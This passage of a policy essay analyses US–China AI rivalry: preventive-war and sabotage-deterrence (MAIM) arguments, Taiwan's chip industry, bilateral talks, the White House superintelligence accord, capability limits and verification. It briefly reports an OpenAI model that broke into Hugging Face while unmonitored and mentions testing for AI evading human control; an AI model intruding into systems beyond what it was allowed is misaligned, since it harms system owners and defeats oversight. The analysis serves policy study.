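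Both states would gain from a deal that left A with 55 permanently. A would get more than the 50 it expects from war, and B would keep 45 instead of the 30 it expects from fighting today. But after the breakthrough, B would expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would have no reason to keep the deal. A can foresee this, so it attacks before the breakthrough.

If the breakthrough happens with probability p, waiting is worth 60 − 40p to A. Attacking is better when 40p is greater than the damage war would do to A, which in this example means when p is above 25%. If the damage would be more than 40, A waits even when it is certain to fall behind. Nuclear weapons raise the damage far above 40, so A waits unless it believes B's breakthrough would threaten its survival and not just its share.

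### Would either country really do it?

Rendall and colleagues warn of preventive war but also give good reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over data centres that appear to be doing harmless work. Rendall and colleagues see more danger if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they point out that the United States has risked nuclear war before, in the Cuban missile crisis.

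In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and American leaders had a much clearer idea of what a bomb could do than anyone has of what superintelligence could do. China tested a bomb in 1964.

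Rendall and colleagues observe that scepticism about superintelligence makes leaders careless about uncontrolled AI but less likely to fight a preventive war. Persuading leaders of the danger could have the opposite effects. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a greater fear of catastrophe makes a pause more attractive. But the same fear would give a country that had paused a stronger reason to attack one that had not.

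Their argument is more convincing about misjudgement than about a planned war. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far behind the same published model was differed by about six months, and governments know much less about each other's secret systems. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines or make missile defence nearly perfect, either of which could leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even so, a government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might act too quickly in a crisis that began over something else.

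### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states would be tempted to attack, and they want to use that temptation to keep the peace. They argue that if one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, fearing either that it would succeed and make its owner dominant or that it would fail and release an AI nobody could control. Since every country would expect to be sabotaged, none would try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

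They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings;
2. secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

If it worked, deterrence through mutual sabotage would restrain both countries and leave more time for safety work, whereas export controls are meant to slow only China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider this deterrence promising for that reason but warn that it could lead to military escalation.

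Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes MAIM as partly a forecast of what states will do. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. Little public evidence supports this. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, China does not seem to have publicly threatened sabotage in response.

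### The objections, and the replies

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's work. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot detect a better algorithm or show whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would push countries to accept inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was following the rules. They admit that this is still speculative.

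The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. AI improves gradually, and nobody can say which model would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the ladder of responses in advance and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Publishing the ladder would clarify the responses but not what would trigger them. They worry most about AI that does AI research entirely by itself, but a company could approach that point over many months with no clear moment when it got there.

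A country might protect its data centres by burying them or spreading the work among many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that burying them would work well. It could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage the project. Spreading the work is a stronger defence, because an attacker would need a larger attack to find and disable more sites. Once training is finished, the developer can also copy the model elsewhere, so destroying the original data centre may achieve little.

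Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so a developer may not recognise sabotage. But a developer that blames an ordinary bug has no new reason to fear its rival and will probably start again. Although the policy is meant to prevent accidents, it could cause them if corrupted training leaves a powerful model with faults that its makers never find.

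The most serious danger is escalation. In the example with states A and B, suppose that A loses only 2 by attempting sabotage and that the sabotage always works. Since A would lose 40 from the breakthrough, sabotage is worth trying if the breakthrough has more than a 5% chance of happening. But if the sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war in which A would lose 1,000, A's expected loss from sabotage rises from 2 to 52. That is more than 40, so A should hold back even if the breakthrough is certain.

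Hendrycks and colleagues propose lowering this risk by favouring cyberattacks over bombs, placing data centres far from cities and making sure each side understands the other's signals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI projects might become very resistant to hacking and secret sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes is only partly reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's programme and American cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's, with Israel joining in those on Iran. None of these led to a nuclear war, but Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

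In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics and restated the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance, and that the resulting threats of attack need stabilising measures. If they are right about how governments would behave, clear signals and inspections would be useful even to people who dislike deterrence. But the threats would still be unreliable, because a government could attack too late or attack a project that was never dangerous.

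### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. The sites provided commercial cloud services, and the strikes were not meant to stop anyone rushing to build superintelligence. But the damage shows that an attacker can put a data centre out of action without advanced missiles, which supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that these buildings are vulnerable.

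The harm from an attack on a data centre would be hard to limit, because banks, shops and government offices may use the same data centre as an AI developer. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would let an attacker spare ordinary services, but an attacker in a hurry might not check. Building data centres in remote places would put fewer residents at risk, but it would not protect the customers who depend on the computers.

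### Does Taiwan's chip industry prevent a war or invite one?

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. They say little about how it would do this, and a race could instead make war less likely.

The case for deterrence is that a war would probably stop TSMC's factories and hurt everyone. World compute has been growing so fast that roughly 70% of the AI capacity in use is less than a year old, so losing a year of new chips would leave the world with only about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have. The United States and China both have a strong reason to prevent that. China gets much of its AI compute from Nvidia chips that TSMC makes, which it imports, smuggles or rents abroad.

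China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running. They depend on ASML's machines and on foreign parts and engineers, all of which the United States and its allies would try to cut off. An invasion might stop other countries from getting the chips, but it would probably not supply many to China.

China could be tempted to cut the United States off from Taiwan's chip factories. The United States gets far more of the world's new compute than China does, so it would lose more from a long shutdown. Huawei's chips come from factories on the mainland, which might keep working. If the Chinese government believed AI would decide the balance of power, it might accept heavy losses as long as the United States lost more.

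That gain would be slow to arrive, however, so an invasion looks like a poor way to win an AI race. American companies would keep the chips they already had. At the rate projected for 2026, Huawei would need 25 years to match one year of Nvidia's output. Huawei would surely expand in that time, but stopping TSMC would still not give China the lead within a year or two.

Export controls weaken the deterrent somewhat, because China has less to lose from a shutdown if it cannot buy or rent AI chips in peacetime. The November 2026 rule on rented chips and Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia both add to this effect. But China would also lose trade and other kinds of chips, and risk a nuclear war. These consequences probably matter much more to its leaders than access to AI chips.

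New chip factories outside Taiwan have mixed effects. TSMC's plants in Arizona will make the United States less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, so China will gain less by threatening one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more domestic chipmaking for much the same reason. But if the United States needed Taiwan less, Beijing might doubt that it would fight to defend it.

If Chinese leaders thought they would lose the power to disrupt American AI once new chip plants opened outside Taiwan, they would have a reason to act against the island sooner. But China's own chip factories are also improving, so the longer it waits, the less it would lose in a war, which is a reason to delay. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to either reason. Beijing's claim to Taiwan also doesn't depend on chips, since it predates AI chip production there and would remain even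 if TSMC moved every factory to Arizona.

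## Can the two countries keep safety standards while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Neither has promised the other that it will test or delay a model, or open a data centre to inspectors. Each can still keep its own safety rules, and the less burdensome ones make sense whatever the rival does. Rules strict enough to make a country lose its lead are harder to keep, because its government would want proof that the other side was obeying them too.

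### Agreements on paper

The oldest and firmest agreement dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a Chinese government summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. But the agreement covers only the final decision, not the AI warnings and advice a leader might rely on to make it. The two leaders also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, but gave no example of what that would rule out.

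Formal talks on AI had begun in Geneva that May. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese delegation was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America, not the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Its diplomats could discuss relations between the two countries, but they were the wrong people to compare methods for testing AI models.

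The two governments tried again to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent mentioned it first, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In its statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry mentioned promoting AI's development and improving its governance but named no particular danger.

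When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments formally established the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their texts nearly match, and both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American one in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). However, the American text covers "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text covers AI. An executive order of 29 September told officials to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. If the definition covers only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary targeting program might count as an incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

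The White House gave no date for opening the incident channel, as InfoCom pointed out, and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal. Those details matter because a warning could embarrass the country that sends it or help its rival. If an American model broke into Chinese servers, Washington would have to decide whether to admit it before China noticed, and an honest account would show China what the model could do. Either side might also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The two armed forces have now agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which might help if officers answer each other's calls.

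### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the last, no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

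These are different rules. Suppose an officer orders 500 drones into the air at dawn and they choose their own targets until dusk. This satisfies the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first, because nobody took part in the decisions to attack. The last version would forbid very little that either country wants to build, and it is close to what both already accept, since neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's 2022 paper requires a person to approve each attack.

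VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, which could include weapons but does not mention them. Xinhua's Korean service adds that Trump listed SI, along with farm products and energy, as an area where he wanted more cooperation. For now, the only source for the military part is one American official, though he was in the room and China does not seem to have contradicted him.

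TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained which operations are "major", how much a person must do or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also complained that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

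Writing those scenarios together would be a sensible task for the dialogue. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Any such step would work better if it named particular decisions. For example, the two militaries could agree that a person must confirm a missile warning using a second source before any alert goes to a head of state, or that no automated system may fire across an agreed line at sea. Officers can follow rules like these, and the rules reveal little about how either side would fight.

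### What American companies have promised Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the end of September 2026, is an agreement between Trump and American companies, and China has no part in it. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

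1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment of the same controls.
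4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design is sensible. If OpenAI had followed it before July, the internal team in the second layer should have noticed that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not create a common auditor or prescribe a test method, as Kumari points out, so one company's audit could be much easier than another's. The companies promise to meet and develop standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Reports go to the board, and the companies have no duty to publish them or send them to the government. The accord does not define any ability as too dangerous to release, and no test result obliges a company to stop. The four layers also don't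 cover the pace of development or military use.

The government has a separate, voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. That order and a national security memorandum four days later signalled a more cautious approach than Trump had taken in 2025, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). However, the government kept the review's rules secret, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

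Secrecy also does harm abroad, because a Chinese official who wants to argue that the Americans are being careful can cite only a page of promises with no penalties for breaking them and a review whose rules outsiders can't read. Some details of the tests, such as the exact questions, should stay secret because developers could use them to train their models to pass. The US government could still publish which dangers it tests for, what happens after a bad result and how often it has asked for changes.

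Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration of 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies did, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so an American or Chinese signature alone would have changed little. It is more worrying that the two governments, which had already agreed to warn each other, would not join even a weak promise to share alerts more widely.

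### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own security, regardless of what the other does. The two governments would meet to warn each other of new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous AI abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

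Sheehan expects two benefits. Each country would get better at making AI safe, which would protect the other from accidents that cross borders. Each would also know more about the other's precautions. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win the race, and in the models of racing, that assumption can be enough to make both sides race.

He does not expect the two governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", the Americans should not simply believe them. But an hour of technical questions usually shows whether the officials have thought about the danger or are reading a prepared statement. This is a fair way to judge what the officials know, but it doesn't show whether they can make a company delay a release. Ideally, the Chinese team would include the engineers who run the tests and someone with the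 authority to act on the results.

Parallel measures work best for precautions that cause little delay. A country gains from keeping its models from helping terrorists make a virus even if its rival does nothing, and testing for that ability takes little time. Parallel measures are less suited to a six-month pause, because only the country that pauses loses time, while both benefit. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

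### Common tests before release

Bessent went somewhat further in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They could begin by agreeing on what to test for and how to report it. Each country would then write its own questions, test its own companies' models and tell the other whether a model had exceeded an agreed danger level.

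Safety tests can be difficult to share because a good test can also show someone how to do harm. To find out whether a model can help make a pathogen more infectious, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and a list of those steps would help a weapons programme. Sheehan suggests weighing the benefit to safety against the gain in ability. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the rule settles the easy cases. Under it, the two countries could freely share advice on how many attempts to allow a model before declaring it incapable, but not a collection of working attacks on power stations.

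A common testing standard would be useful even if the results stayed private. Today a Chinese company can report a model's hacking scores but not its refusal rates, while an American company reports both using a different method, so neither government can easily tell which model is more dangerous. A shared test would also help companies that want to be careful, because customers could compare their results with those of rivals.

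It would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Stopping a release would require an agreement on what happens after a bad result, and neither government has offered one.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Unlike the accord, the proposal would restrict what developers may do based on a measurement.

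Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one fragment at a time and records the probability, p, that it had given to each fragment that actually came next. Over N fragments,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. If the probability rises to 50%, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and needs no expert judges. It also improves fairly smoothly as developers use more compute, so they could anticipate when a model would reach the limit.

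Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the floor could hold its perplexity there and put its spare compute into reinforcement learning. The limit might then slow the part of training it measured and speed up a part more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

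A limit based on several dangerous abilities would be harder to evade than one based on perplexity, but also harder to agree on. Either limit would also be hard to apply across the United States and China. Perplexity depends on the language, the text and how the model divides the text into fragments. Every test also needs material that the developer has not already used for training, so somebody would have to keep that material secret from both countries' companies and use it to test their unreleased models.

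### What could each side check?

An agreement is easier to check when it limits things that are large and slow to build than when it limits software that an engineer can change in an afternoon.

| Subject of the agreement | What the other side could check | What it could not check without secrets |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Imports, rough factory output and, with suitable software, location | Smuggled chips, exact factory yields, military orders |
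| Data centres | Size, power supply and cooling | Whether the chips serve customers or train a new model |
| Training runs | Amount of compute used, if the owner opens its records | Training data, methods and the model itself |
| Released models | Dangerous abilities and refusals | Stronger models that the company has not released |
| Deployed weapons | Types, rough numbers and some exercises | How much the software decides by itself |

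Chips are the best starting point for inspections because so few factories make them. Inspectors at a dozen plants could count most of the world's new supply. But they would also learn how many of SMIC's chips are faulty, which American officials would like to know when they design the next export control. Software that reports a chip's location raises a similar concern. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained hidden features for tracking or controlling them.

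Inspectors cannot tell from satellite images whether a data centre is training a model or handling a busy day of customer requests, so they would need its usage records. They could check those records by rerunning a small, randomly chosen part of the training and comparing the result with a saved copy of the model. This would normally expose the company's data and parameters. A sealed computer at the site could instead do the comparison and report only a yes or a no, much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine for their AI inspectors, but each country would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

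Imperfect inspections can still catch most cheating if they are frequent enough. Suppose that inspectors come every three months and each visit has a 30% chance of discovering a secret training run. If a country needs a year to gain an advantage by cheating, four visits would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of catching it. But in Gan's model of a pause, after two years the trailing country needs less than six months to catch up. Two visits in that time would have only a 51% chance of detecting the run, so inspectors would have to come more often as the pause went on. They would also miss any run at an undeclared site if they visited only declared ones.

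The United States can check China's released models more easily than China can check American ones. American testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it without permission, as CAISI already does, but closed American models can't be downloaded, and their filters and usage limits would hinder Chinese testers. If American companies want China to believe in their precautions, they will probably have to give outside evaluators access. An evaluator from a third country could test the models without the companies having to hand them to a Chinese agency.

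Autonomous weapons are the hardest case. A drone that requires its operator's approval before each attack may need only a software update to attack without it, and it would look the same in a photograph. Records of who approved each attack would be better evidence, but they would also show an enemy how quickly a unit makes decisions and where its communications are weak. The Shenzhen understanding concerns these weapons and has no monitoring. It might still influence what commanders train for, but neither side could rely on it in a war.

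### Would China comply, and would talks slow only America?

Trump has made the sceptics' case himself. After the September summit, he said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most estimates, and argued that the country in the lead should not open its work to the one behind. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News in November that both he and Xi wanted regulations. But VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" the same week.

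There is a serious argument that an agreement based on voluntary reports would bind the United States more tightly than China. American companies publish more about their safety work, journalists investigate them and former employees talk, so the public would have a fair chance of finding out if one of them broke the agreement. A Chinese company working with the PLA could hide much more. By late 2025, Chinese companies had also failed to fulfil the promises they made in Seoul.

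Supporters of talks can cite official Chinese statements on AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on documents such as the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a 2025 action plan. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). His remark is also a complaint about chip controls. Such statements make it easier for Chinese officials to support safety measures, but they are poor evidence of compliance.

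So far the talks have not slowed either side. Washington agreed to the incident channel in September and tightened its controls on chips and rented compute in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The danger at present is more that the dispute over chips could stop the talks. China threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January.

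Whether a real limit would slow only one side depends on its form. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and both countries agree to stop at a level of ability that American companies have just reached. The American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for seven months and catch up. Trump is right about this kind of limit. But if each side may continue once it has proved its safeguards, as Altman and Brockman propose, the American companies would have a seven-month head start on the proof and may keep some of their lead. A freeze on the number of chips would instead favor the United States by preserving its large advantage in compute, so China would have good reason to refuse it.

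China long resisted formal talks on nuclear arms. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that it had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A country that is far behind seldom wants to make the gap permanent, so an agreement on compute would probably have to let China have more chips or give it something else of value.

Sheehan warns against loosening export controls in return for more safety work from China. He thinks the work would be half-hearted and the Americans should reject such an offer. He is right about research and testing, which go badly when nobody cares about the result. His warning applies less well to things that inspectors can count. If a government shuts down a data centre in return for a concession, the shutdown has the same effect whether or not the government sincerely cares about AI safety.

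### What the Cold War shows

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements while they were competing bitterly. They set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. That August, together with Britain, they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could verify. The ban left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because the two countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted seven. Both countries continued testing underground.

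The later treaties show that a rival's cheating can be detected and that a rival sometimes complies. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke a treaty on missile defence. Under a treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years. The United States still did not trust the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had agreed to be monitored.

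The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections and worked much worse. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In some respects AI is more like biology than like missiles, since a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment and a small team can do a lot of harm. A promise not to train a dangerous model would have the same weakness as the convention if inspectors had no access to training records.

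Even arms limits that both sides obeyed sometimes moved the competition elsewhere. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries kept fitting more warheads to each missile. A limit on chips could similarly push companies to develop better algorithms.

The Cold War is also a poor guide because AI changes much faster than missiles did. The 1972 agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, and the missiles it covered did not become obsolete in that time. A frontier model is out of date within months, so a treaty that named particular models or test scores would be obsolete before anyone ratified it. The superpowers also negotiated mostly about weapons that their governments owned. Washington and Beijing would be limiting private companies' main product, and those companies would have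 a good deal of influence over what their governments were willing to sign.
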